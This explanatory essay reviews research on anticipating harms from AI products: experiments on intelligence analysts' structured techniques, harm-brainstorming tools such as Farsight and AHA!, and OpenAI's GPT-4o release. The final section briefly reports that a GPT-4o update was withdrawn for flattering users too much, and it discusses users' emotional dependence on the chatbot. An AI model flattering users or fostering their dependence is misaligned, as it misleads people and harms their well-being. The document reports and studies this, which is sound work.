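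Some success-driven harms will take a decade or more to appear. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts over such periods in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, using questions from 1988 and 1997 that could not be fully resolved until 2022. They chose subjects that change slowly and have a known history, national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Accuracy fell faster over time on topics where experts did no better than others even in the short run. The effects of a new kind of AI product could easily be such a topic, since nobody has yet seen one used by most of the population.

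## Structured analytic techniques: tests on intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies adopted most of their structured analytic techniques (SATs) because the procedures seemed sensible, and began requiring them before anyone had tested them properly. Psychologists have since run experiments on one of the best known, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and found that it didn't make analysts more accurate. They have paid less attention to the techniques a company would need for imagining new harms.

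### Why agencies adopted the techniques

Structured analytic techniques were optional for analysts until after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, which reviewers blamed partly on intelligence failures. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), the US Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 made the techniques mandatory, and Britain and other Western countries carried out similar reforms.

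In the Iraq case, analysts had settled too early on the belief that the country had weapons of mass destruction. Karvetski and Mandel recall in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020) that significant evidence for the war came from an informant code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about working on Iraq's biological weapons. In the CIA's *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004), the head of the agency's analysts compares their job to doing a 1,000-piece jigsaw with 200 pieces and no picture on the box. One of the promised remedies is "employing contrarian analyses".

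*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, divides SATs into three types, following a government guide. The table applies one technique of each type to the AI tool that writes job applications.

| Type | Purpose | Example | Question about the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Make assumptions and reasoning visible | Key assumptions check | We assume employers will keep reading applications. Why? |
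| Contrarian | Challenge the prevailing view | Devil's advocacy | What is the best case against releasing it? |
| Imaginative | Find new perspectives and possible futures | Structured brainstorming | How might hiring change if nearly everyone used it? |

### How ACH can favour a weak explanation

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a diagnostic technique. The analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent). The analyst removes evidence that doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses, adds up only the negative ratings, and chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The remaining steps include checking whether the result depends on a few pieces of evidence and listing future events that would support or undermine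 it.

In the invented example below, a school's maths results fell after it introduced an AI tutor. The ratings come from an example by Mandel and colleagues.

| Evidence | Students stopped practising | The exam was harder |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor's heaviest users lost the most marks | 2 | 0 |
| Most requests asked for full solutions | 2 | 0 |
| Homework marks rose while exam marks fell | 2 | 1 |
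| Students asked their teachers fewer questions | 2 | 0 |
| Geometry marks rose, though students used the tutor most for geometry | −2 | −1 |
| **ACH score (negative ratings only)** | **−2** | **−1** |

ACH favours the explanation that the exam was harder, although only one piece of evidence supports it, and only weakly. Four pieces strongly support the other explanation, but ACH doesn't count them.

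A better method would ask how much more likely each finding is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose each of the first four findings is twice as likely if students stopped practising, and the geometry result is a quarter as likely. If the findings are independent, the evidence as a whole favours lost practice by

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ¼ = 4 to 1.

Heuer, the CIA analyst who devised ACH, wanted to stop people from collecting support for a favourite theory. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the counting rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but the rise in geometry marks doesn't refute the idea that students stopped practising, because the school may also have hired a good geometry teacher.

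The scores also depend on how readily an analyst gives a −2. Suppose three analysts agree that five findings count weakly against explanation A, and that three findings count more strongly against explanation B. All three score A at −5. An analyst who gives −2 freely scores B at −6 and chooses A, while one who hardly ever gives it scores B at −3 and chooses B. The third rates two of the findings against B at −2 and the other at −1, so the explanations tie.

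### Fifty British analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. They randomly chose half to take the organisation's ACH course first and then use the technique in the experiment. The other half took the course after the experiment and could work however they liked during it.

The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the local population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), which of 12 features the man had, and how common each feature was in each tribe. For example, 90% of the Conda were under 40, compared with 10% of the Acanda. If the features are independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities are 8% for Acanda, 15% for Bango, 46% for Conda and 31% for Dengo.

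On average, the analysts who used ACH were wrong by 26 percentage points per tribe, and the others by 21. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and with 25 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference. The experiment gives no sign of the benefit agencies expected, but it doesn't prove that ACH makes analysts less accurate.

Both groups were less accurate than someone who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25%, who would have been wrong by about 13 points. The main reason is that the analysts' four probabilities added up to far more than 100%, an example of the unpacking effect. The average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

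ACH did make analysts much better at recognising which features were informative (their judgments had a correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 without ACH). But the analysts who recognised them best were hardly more accurate about the tribes. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH makes analysts look closely at each piece of evidence but includes a poor rule for combining the pieces.

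### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues then improved the analysts' answers without asking them anything further. First, they corrected each person's probabilities so that they added up to 100%, changing them as little as possible. For *n* probabilities, this normally means subtracting an equal share of the excess from each:

corrected probability = original probability − (total − 1) / *n*

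For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%. Subtracting 5 points from each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. If this would make a probability negative, the method sets it to zero and adjusts the others. This correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each answer by the total, as in the earlier job-application example, worked slightly better, reducing the error to 13 points.

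The second step was to average the corrected answers of different analysts. If one says 36% for Conda and another says 54%, their average of 45% is closer to the correct 46% than either answer. Averaging the answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61% less than at the start. Groups of just three were enough to get most of the benefit from averaging.

That 61% exaggerates how much knowledge the two steps extracted. When Mandel and colleagues applied them to random numbers, the error fell by about as much. Random answers average about 25% for each tribe, which happens to be fairly close to the truth in this problem. Still, the analysts' averaged answers had a smaller error than the 13 points that equal probabilities would give. They also ranked the tribes more accurately as more analysts' answers were averaged, which didn't happen with random numbers.

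Rescaling had not improved the foxes' forecasts about Canada enough to save them, but a similar correction helped here, partly because the experimenters had fixed the four tribes in advance. A release team writes its own list of stories, so averaging would be easier for it to adopt than this correction. Several employees could each estimate the chance of one clearly defined harm, without seeing one another's answers, and the company could take the mean.

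### What the analysts wrote down

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of the same 50 analysts. The two papers therefore report one experiment, and their results don't count as two separate failures of ACH.

Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's rule of counting just the contrary evidence. Another 19 added up the evidence on both sides, which is more sensible but isn't ACH. Nine of the 25 reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table. Sixteen of the untrained analysts had drawn a table without being told to, so the experiment compared two groups that both used some structure. It tested ACH as people apply it after a half-day course, which is the right test for an organisation deciding whether to pay for the course.

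ACH has no step for the size of each tribe, and only three trained analysts took size into account, compared with 13 untrained ones. On the 12 features alone, the man is most likely to be Acanda (36%, against 33% for Conda). Acanda falls to last place only because so few people in the region belong to it. A company would make the same mistake if it judged a warning about a new product feature by how well the details fit, without asking how often such warnings had come true. Nine trained analysts and eight untrained ones picked the correct tribe.

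Analysts may also be less one-sided than ACH assumes. When 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets chose between pairs of hypotheses, 66% weighed the evidence for and against each, 19% relied on supporting evidence, and 15% relied on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. When the credibility of the evidence changed in a way that should have mattered, 98% of those who weighed both kinds changed their answer, compared with only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence.

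### The dispute over the evidence

Supporters of ACH can object that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel tried to meet this objection by asking 227 members of the public to judge whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist. The participants got vague evidence, such as a background check that made one answer "likely" or a tip from an informant of uncertain reliability. Those who used ACH were no more consistent in their judgements than those who didn't. Because the evidence was vague, the task had no correct answers, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy.

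Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a step-by-step version of Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Neither made people more accurate, and ACH made their probabilities less coherent. People using ACH also tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. A release team could easily make the same mistake by counting five news articles that repeat one user's complaint as five separate pieces of evidence.

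Stephen Coulthart, who studies intelligence analysis, had reached a much more favourable conclusion. Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviews research on 12 techniques and finds "moderate to strong evidence" for three: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. In a 2017 article, Coulthart wrote that ACH had "a highly credible evidence base".

Mandel and colleagues call that verdict unwarranted. The earlier ACH experiments were small, some had no proper control group, and nearly all measured bias rather than accuracy. In one, with only 24 participants, ACH reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) in people with no analysis experience but not in analysts. Coulthart's own findings also count against ACH's central rule of looking for contrary evidence, since the dissertation concludes that weighing evidence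 matters more.

The critics have the better case on ACH, because their experiments came after Coulthart's review and were larger. However, David Mandel co-wrote all four of the critical papers described here. Karvetski and Mandel do also cite a 2019 experiment by Martha Whitesmith, who worked separately and found that ACH didn't reduce confirmation bias. Coulthart's other two recommendations, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, still have some experimental support, though mostly from experiments on people who aren't intelligence analysts.

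The agencies could have settled much of this themselves, but Artner and colleagues, who interviewed staff in 2014, found that no agency routinely measured how often analysts used SATs or whether the techniques improved their work. In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, a third said they never used SATs.

Artner and colleagues also read 63 intelligence papers, of which 18 showed signs of using a SAT. Those 18 considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others mostly assumed that current trends would continue. This is weak evidence of better foresight, because many of the 18 used alternative scenarios, which by design describe more than one outcome. Analysts may also have saved the techniques for the most uncertain topics, and the reviewers didn't check whether the additional outcomes included the ones that later happened.

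Defenders of scenarios could call this last test unfair. Artner and colleagues cite Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson, who argue that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict one. This reasonably answers Tetlock's finding that scenarios made experts less accurate. But to prepare policymakers, a set of scenarios still has to include something close to what happens.

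### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

In devil's advocacy, someone argues against the group's preferred view whether or not they believe the argument. Coulthart's dissertation supports the practice and finds that conflict tends to improve analysis. But Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which a devil's advocate didn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes left them more confident in the view they already preferred.

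One possible reason is that a group may treat an objection as a test its plan has passed, even if the person raising it gave up after a few minutes. A colleague who truly thinks the launch is a mistake is harder to dismiss than an advocate everyone knows is playing a part, and may know something the others don't. The engineer in Klein's story knew that the software would run too slowly on a laptop, a problem that an advocate chosen at random might never have thought of.

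Artner and colleagues raise a similar question about a CIA paper that used a Team A/Team B exercise, in which two groups argue for different conclusions. They wanted the paper to disclose whether the analysts really disagreed or had been assigned sides. A release committee should ask the same about any objections it hears. If several people privately oppose a launch, the committee would learn more from them than from an appointed advocate. An advocate may be useful when everyone seems to agree, provided that nobody treats a poorly argued objection as evidence that the product is safe.

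### Forty minutes of training

Another approach is to train people to notice their own biases. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested such training on 71 experts who had helped to write a European country's national risk assessment, more than half of that country's national risk analysts. They also tested 118 master's students taking courses related to risk.

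The questions measured whether people looked for evidence that could prove them wrong. A product manager who believes that users love a feature might fail to do this by interviewing its heaviest users but nobody who had stopped using it. The training took about 40 minutes and included a short lecture and a group exercise called Carter Racing. The exercise is based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, so participants practised something close to a release decision.

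The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students from the start, even on questions unrelated to risk. Both groups improved by similar amounts after the training, but neither came close to eliminating the bias. Everyone took the training, so Heerma van Voss and colleagues can't rule out that practice on the first test's similar questions caused the improvement. They also gave the second test straight after the training and didn't measure whether anyone's risk forecasts became more accurate.

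Analysts and students tended to think they were less biased than the average person, but their ratings of their own bias had no relationship to their scores. A company therefore can't pick fair-minded people for a release committee by asking them how biased they are.

### Which techniques suit a release decision

ACH helps people choose between hypotheses already written down. In the tribe problem, the researchers supplied all four hypotheses. ACH's first step is to identify every possible hypothesis, but Dhami and colleagues note that it's unclear how analysts should select them. If nobody on a team has thought of a harm, it won't have a column in the table.

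A table of this kind could be more useful after a release, when people disagree about why something went wrong. For instance, comparing the evidence with each possible explanation for the lower grades at the University of Maryland would have made it easier to see that low usage was hard to reconcile with harm from the tutor itself. The team would also have to count the evidence that supports each explanation.

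To find new harms before a release, a team mainly needs contrarian and imaginative techniques, but researchers have tested few of these on analysts. The most relevant experiments are probably the premortem trials with programme managers and officer cadets. Coulthart's review found that working face to face makes brainstorming groups less creative, which supports Klein's rule that people write down their reasons alone before anyone speaks.

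One technique in the papers that Artner and colleagues reviewed is much like the harmful-success prompt. In a "what if" exercise, analysts from several agencies assumed that a damaging event had happened and worked out what could have caused it and what would follow. They did not estimate how likely the event was, so there was no estimate for a vivid story to inflate.

A key assumptions check is a diagnostic technique, but it can also uncover harms. In one CIA paper, analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely held view, set out the evidence for and against each, and considered what would follow if that assumption were wrong. The designers of infinite scroll might have listed the assumption that people will stop when they've had enough. For the job-application tool, questioning the assumption that employers will keep reading applications leads directly to an aggregate harm. Such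 assumptions are hard to notice because they may seem too obvious to write down.

Analysts also draw up indicators, signs they agree in advance to watch for. If the company worried that employers would stop reading applications, it could track the share of jobs that go to people the employer already knows. But Artner and colleagues warn that indicators rely on historical precedents, which may not hold when something new happens. If employers switched to unpaid tests instead, the company could miss the change because it was tracking only that share.

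## Tools that help developers imagine AI harms

Structured analytic techniques leave people to think of the harms themselves, which many AI developers are not used to doing. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts for AI applications. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about potential harms while writing prompts, but none of the other six did. One engineer admitted avoiding compliance checklists wherever possible.

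Researchers have built several tools that give such developers a starting point, such as a list of people the product might affect or a story about one of its users. In experiments, some of these tools led people to list more harms, or a wider variety. But most of the tools start from a fault or from misuse. Nobody seems to have checked whether the listed harms later happened.

### How the tools generate harms

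The name AHA! stands for "Anticipating Harms of AI". As Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) explain in *AHA!*, the tool works in four steps:

1. The developer describes the planned product and lists ways it might misbehave, such as rejecting a good job applicant.
2. A language model suggests people and groups whom the product might affect.
3. The tool draws up a table with a row for each group and a column for each kind of misbehaviour. In each cell, it writes the beginning of a short story. For example, it asks the reader to imagine being a social media user whose harmless post the system has labelled toxic, and breaks off at "you may be harmed because".
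4. Paid online workers and a language model finish the stories, and the developer reviews the results.

Buçinca and colleagues collected 4,113 endings for five products, including a hiring tool and a system for diagnosing disease. Only 7% made no sense or described no harm. The model, GPT-3, wrote more about lost opportunities and poor service, while the workers wrote more about legal trouble and damaged reputations. Together they covered more kinds of harm than either did alone. For the hiring tool, the combined list had 13.6 kinds per affected group, while each separate list had about 11. However, the combined list had six endings per story and each separate list had three, so asking the workers for six might have widened their list too.

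*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) uses a similar table, but with biases in place of misbehaviour. It starts from five biases that can enter a system at different stages, such as training data that leaves out part of the population. The tool turns each bias into a short scenario, and human participants and a language model judge which harms could follow. In trials on diagnosis and hiring, the harms that people linked to a bias depended on the setting. These links could help a developer trace a harm back to a decision about data or design, but they are only links that people find plausible.

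Farsight works inside the program where a developer writes prompts. Each time the developer runs a prompt, Farsight compares it with more than 3,000 news reports about AI failures and harms, and shows a stronger warning if many are similar. Clicking the warning opens a sidebar with headlines about similar incidents and a list of possible uses, sorted into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuse. The developer can then open a diagram that branches from the product to its uses, then to the people affected, then to the harms. A language model fills in the branches, which the developer can edit or delete.

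RiskLens relies more heavily on past incidents. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, had a language model describe products and incidents by eight features, including the technology, the field and the scale of operation. When a developer enters a new product, the tool gives each past incident a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 otherwise, and *s* is how similar their descriptions are. The tool learned the weights β and the constant *b* from examples, and the function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The developer sees the five incidents with the highest scores, each with a scenario in which something similar happens to the new product. For a digital wallet, RiskLens suggested a case in which users of the chatbot service Character.AI could see other people's private conversations.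 A simpler method that compared only the descriptions suggested a dispute over the images used to train an image generator.

### Farsight's effect on what people list

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 people at a large US technology company, half of them software engineers. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, harms an AI email summariser could cause. They then considered a classifier for toxic comments, using one of three randomly assigned aids: Farsight, a "Lite" version without the diagram, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on modelling harms with a list of 20 types of harm. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

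On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first, those who had used the Lite version listed 3.0 more, and those who had used the guide listed 0.1 fewer. The gains are encouraging because participants did the last task without the tool, though they did it right after using it and on a product much like the one in the first task. The Lite version's result contradicts Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the full version, which requires more input from the user, was more effective on every measure.

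In another comparison, 28 people used both the guide and one version of Farsight, on different products. They listed about four more harms with Farsight. This result is less impressive, because they could include harms that the language model had written.

Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored the harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid each person had used. They found no significant difference in quality, but their agreement was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. Ratings this inconsistent could easily hide a real difference in quality, in either direction.

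Participants also thought aloud, which gives some idea of where they looked for harms. At first, most of them considered how the feature might fail, for instance by summarising an email wrongly. After using any of the three aids, especially Farsight, more of them began by considering who would use the feature and how.

Farsight also had the largest effect on whether people considered what the paper calls cascading harms. This category is close to success-driven harm because it includes harms that occur even though the feature works as expected. But it also includes the knock-on effects of errors, and the paper's example of a feature working as expected is students using AI to cheat on homework, which is misuse. The results therefore can't show how many people thought of a success-driven harm.

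Several participants disliked seeing harms without remedies. One felt anxious about misuse they could do little to stop, and another warned that people have a limited "empathy quota", which a long list of harms might use up on the wrong problems.

### Stories about health apps

In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models to write stories and had people identify the harms. They began with 38 ideas for consumer health products. For each idea, a model generated situations in which someone might use the product, simulated a scene between the people involved, and condensed it into a short story.

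In one example, a university therapy service uses a product called MoodCapture to scan students' faces for signs of depression before each video session. A student in serious distress keeps smiling, and the product gives a low risk score. The therapist trusts the score, doesn't ask about suicide and offers advice on managing time. The student feels unseen and stops coming.

The experiment had 45 participants, mostly with technical backgrounds, in three groups of 15. After a short tutorial, one group went straight to the main task. A second group first read two stories about the same product, one good and one bad. The third first explored such a pair of stories in a discussion of about 15 minutes with an AI moderator and two AI "experts". The main task was to fill in part of a model card, a document that describes an AI system's uses and limits, by writing at least two good and two bad use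 cases. Zhao and colleagues sorted the harms into 17 types.

| | No story | Read the stories | Discussed the stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms listed | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm mentioned | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share in the three commonest types | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Entropy | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |

The three commonest types were damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. Entropy measures how widely the answers were spread:

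H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in type *i*. An entropy of 2.33 is what the group would have scored by spreading its answers evenly over five types, and 3.70 corresponds to 13 types. The groups listed similar numbers of harms, so the stories made the answers more varied without making the lists much longer. Benefits followed the same pattern, with 7, 10 and 18 types.

Zhao and colleagues report these differences as highly significant, with t-statistics as large as 686. That isn't credible for 45 people, and probably comes from counting computer-generated resamples of the data as new participants. In a rough calculation that counts each person once, the discussion group is still well ahead of the group without stories, by about 3.9 standard errors. The gap between reading the stories and having none is only 1.7 standard errors, which could be due to chance.

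It is also unclear how much the stories contributed to the discussion group's result. Its members spent longer on the subject, and the AI agents raised ethical concerns and asked questions, so people may have repeated harms that an agent had just mentioned. Four of the group's 17 types appeared in only one answer each, and the two people who classified the answers agreed only moderately.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a list covering many types of harm isn't necessarily a good one. If a mood scanner's main danger is to users' health, a team that lists three serious health risks will score lower than one that lists three far-fetched harms of different types.

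Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 participants simulated by a language model, and the three groups came out in the same order. But in the simulated discussion group, cultural harms and the alienation of social groups made up 35% of the answers, compared with 4% among the real participants.

Stories may also reach people that checklists don't. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) uses stories to engage developers who doubt that responsible-AI work applies to them.

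### Futures written by prospective users

Researchers or language models supply most of the scenarios in these tools. Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and colleagues have instead asked people whom a technology might affect to write the scenarios. In one survey, 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators imagined how generative AI could harm the news environment. In another, 106 people in the United States wrote short stories about the good or bad effects of personal chatbots and explained which of their values were at stake. The effects they described varied with their backgrounds and their attitudes to AI.

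Tantalaki and colleagues cite this kind of work to support the view that ordinary people may notice everyday consequences that experts overlook. That seems most likely for proportional harms. For example, someone who lives alone may find it easier than an engineer does to imagine preferring a chatbot to phoning a friend.

Harms that come from many people using a product are harder for a single user to see. A job applicant might write a cheerful story about an AI tool that produces excellent applications. A recruiter who never uses the tool but would have to read a thousand of those applications might write a very different story. A company that wants to find such harms should also invite people who would deal with its users.

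### Whether the tools look for harms of success

The way each tool begins its scenarios largely determines whether it will prompt people to think of success-driven harms.

| Tool | Where the imagined harm starts | How scale comes in |
|---|---|---|
| AHA! | A wrong prediction | Compares one error with repeated errors |
| ECHO | A bias in the data, the model or its use | Includes a category for harms to society |
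| Speculative stories | Mostly something the AI gets wrong about a person | Hardly at all |
| RiskLens | A past incident | Matches the product's scale to the incident's |
| Farsight | A use of the product | Includes people who don't use it |

When AHA!'s stories start with an error, they leave out harms caused by a product's success. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether people imagined different types of harm when an error was repeated than when it happened once, and found no significant difference. But the wording of their example changed only from "a post" to "posts", which readers could easily miss, and repeated errors aren't the same as wide adoption.

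A developer could adapt AHA! quite easily, because developers choose the columns. For a hiring tool, one column could be "the system judges every applicant as intended, and nearly every employer uses it". An applicant completing the story might then describe an aggregate harm, in which someone who just misses the cut-off at one company now misses it everywhere, whereas managers used to disagree about borderline candidates.

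The speculative stories could change in the same way. Zhao and colleagues instruct the model to show what goes wrong and what the AI misses or misinterprets. If MoodCapture were always right, therapists might lose practice at noticing distress themselves, but a model following those instructions would be unlikely to write that story.

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to name one specific risk in fewer than ten words. One of its categories covers environmental and socioeconomic harms, so the model could suggest a harm caused by the product's success. But the prompt doesn't mention how many people use the product, and the word limit leaves little room for a chain of events like the one that ends with employers ignoring applications.

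RiskLens includes scale as a feature and gives it the third-largest weight of the original eight. But this only makes the tool favour incidents that happened at a similar scale. It doesn't prompt anyone to imagine a small product becoming a large one. After the user study, Tang and colleagues added 13 features, including whether a harm stays contained or spreads virally. The tool gave that feature a weight of 0.006, indistinguishable from zero. The weights come from GPT-4o's ratings of which incidents were relevant, so the low weight reflects GPT-4o's judgement more than whether the spread of a harm matters.

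Farsight is the most promising of these tools for finding harms that come from a product's success, because it covers intended uses and indirect effects. Most of its published sample output for the toxicity classifier concerns errors, bias or misuse. But some of the output describes how customer service agents might lose the skill of recognising abusive customers, and how armed forces might feel pressure to adopt the technology because others had.

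Such suggestions help only if the developer keeps them. In Wang and colleagues' illustrative story, a teacher called Rosa is building a tool to give feedback on essays. Farsight suggests that teachers might lose their jobs, and Rosa deletes this as irrelevant. That is sensible for one teacher in one school, but a company planning to sell the same tool to every school should keep the suggestion.

Participants disagreed over a similar case, in which Farsight suggested that students who didn't use an AI maths tutor might feel left behind. Some considered this crucial, while others argued that a product can't be responsible for harm to people who don't use it. A team should settle this question before it edits the list, because it will miss many aggregate harms if it accepts the second view.

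### Past incidents and ready-made lists

A tool that retrieves past incidents can't retrieve a harm that has never happened. Rosa ran into a version of this problem when most of the articles Farsight found were about students cheating with AI and few were about teachers grading with it. Farsight's warning symbol could make this worse, because its strength depends on how many past reports resemble the prompt. A product whose harms would be entirely new may produce no warning, and a developer could take that as reassurance.

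Still, an incident from another field can suggest a mechanism that the new product shares, as in the digital wallet example. A team building an AI companion could learn something from infinite scroll even though the technology is different. None of these studies compared a tool that shows incidents with a version that doesn't. Farsight's Lite version kept the incidents and removed only the diagram. The studies therefore can't show whether incidents narrow or broaden people's thinking.

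Lists written by a language model raise a similar worry. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) warns that biases in a model's training data may carry over into the harms it suggests. People who all start from the same model's list could also miss the same harms.

Farsight's users became better at listing many harms on their own, which counts against the simplest version of this worry. But the group could still cover fewer harms overall if everyone added the same ones. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much people's lists overlapped with and without the tool.

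The nine responsible-AI professionals whom Buçinca and colleagues interviewed said AHA! had shown them harms they wouldn't have thought of. They disagreed about whether developers should see its list at the start or only after making their own. Making their own list first seems safer, for the same reason that Klein has people write alone before anyone speaks, and it takes only a few minutes. The professionals also pointed out that developers who use the tool have to review harms instead of thinking them up, which can be demanding when there are hundreds.

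### Comparing predictions with later events

Most of these studies used hypothetical products, so there were no later events to compare with people's lists. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, tested three prominent assessment forms by having teams fill them in for one of two imaginary video chatbots. It concluded that such forms could help people imagine harms.

In 2020, the AI conference NeurIPS began requiring authors to describe the broader impacts of their research, including possible harms. The resulting statements contain many predictions about real work. Wang and colleagues summarise several analyses of these statements, which found that authors tended to mention the same topics, such as privacy and bias, and often gave few specifics. No well-known study seems to have checked which of the predicted harms occurred.

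Such a study would be difficult because a claim that a method "could increase bias" is almost impossible to disprove, and the method may reach the public years later as a small part of someone else's product. Predictions about a finished product would be easier to check, particularly if they specified who would be harmed and by when.

Allmendinger and colleagues come closer to what is needed by comparing company filings with recorded incidents. They gave both the same labels, including the type of harm and whether it arises from what the system can do, from people's interaction with it or at the level of society. A developer could label its own list of imagined harms the same way and compare it with what happened after release. The comparison would be rough, because a general warning about job losses would get the same credit as a precise account of how they would come about.

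RiskLens has been tested on products newer than its training data, but not on whether it predicts the harms that later occur. Tang and colleagues trained it on data up to October 2024 and then applied it to 150 products from the following 20 months. GPT-4o rated its suggested incident as more relevant than the simpler method's for 85% of the products. This test was not fully independent, because the tool had also been trained on GPT-4o's ratings. However, GPT-4o agreed with a human rater on 86% of a sample of 50 earlier comparisons. In a separate study, 21 people rated their own plans for assessing risk more highly after using the tool, but there was no comparison group.

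The same data could support a much better test. Tang and colleagues have 9,688 products from before November 2024 and 1,688 incidents that they added later. Researchers could have the tool suggest harms for those products using only the older incidents, then look for the products in the later incidents. They would need to focus on products that became popular, because most small products would never appear in an incident database. They would also need to include popular products with no recorded harm, to count false alarms.

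## GPT-4o: what OpenAI foresaw about emotional reliance and what its release tests missed

OpenAI foresaw that users might become emotionally attached to GPT-4o, but this did little to change what it released. The company launched the model in ChatGPT in May 2024 and wrote about the risk that August. In April 2025 it released an update, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's later estimates imply that more than a million people a week show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

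### The warning in the system card

A system card is a developer's public account of a model's risks and how the developer tested for them. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes work with more than 100 outside testers between March and June 2024. In early testing, OpenAI noticed people using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these remarks seemed harmless but wanted to study what happens over longer periods.

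OpenAI also suggested that people could form social relationships with the model and need less human company, which might help lonely people but damage healthy relationships. A model that remembers details about its users and completes tasks for them could also make them dependent on it. None of this requires a fault or a malicious user, so OpenAI had described a success-driven harm, and mostly a proportional one.

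OpenAI did not estimate how many people might become emotionally dependent on GPT-4o, or how badly, and said only that it intended to study the matter further. It did measure persuasion, surveying more than 3,800 people to see how far the model's voice could shift political opinions. Persuasion was one of four risks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, along with cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and the model acting autonomously. If a model scored "high" on any of these, OpenAI would not release it until safeguards had brought the score down. Emotional reliance had no score, so it could not block a release under this framework.

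### The study with MIT

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, that ChatGPT's humanlike voice mode prompted OpenAI's first study of how the chatbot affected users' emotional well-being. OpenAI's safety researchers ran the study with a team at MIT in autumn 2024, so it tested GPT-4o before the update that made the model more flattering.

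In one part of *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as users seeking support or the chatbot using pet names. Among about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, most showed any given sign rarely or never, but for a small number, some signs appeared in more than half of their conversations.

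The other part was a randomised trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished.

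On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels.

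The trial can't show that heavy use caused these problems, because participants chose how long to chat. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more.

OpenAI had expected voice to be the main danger. But among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those using voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text. This comparison may understate the harm from voice, because it leaves out any harm voice causes by keeping people talking longer. People with the engaging voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text.

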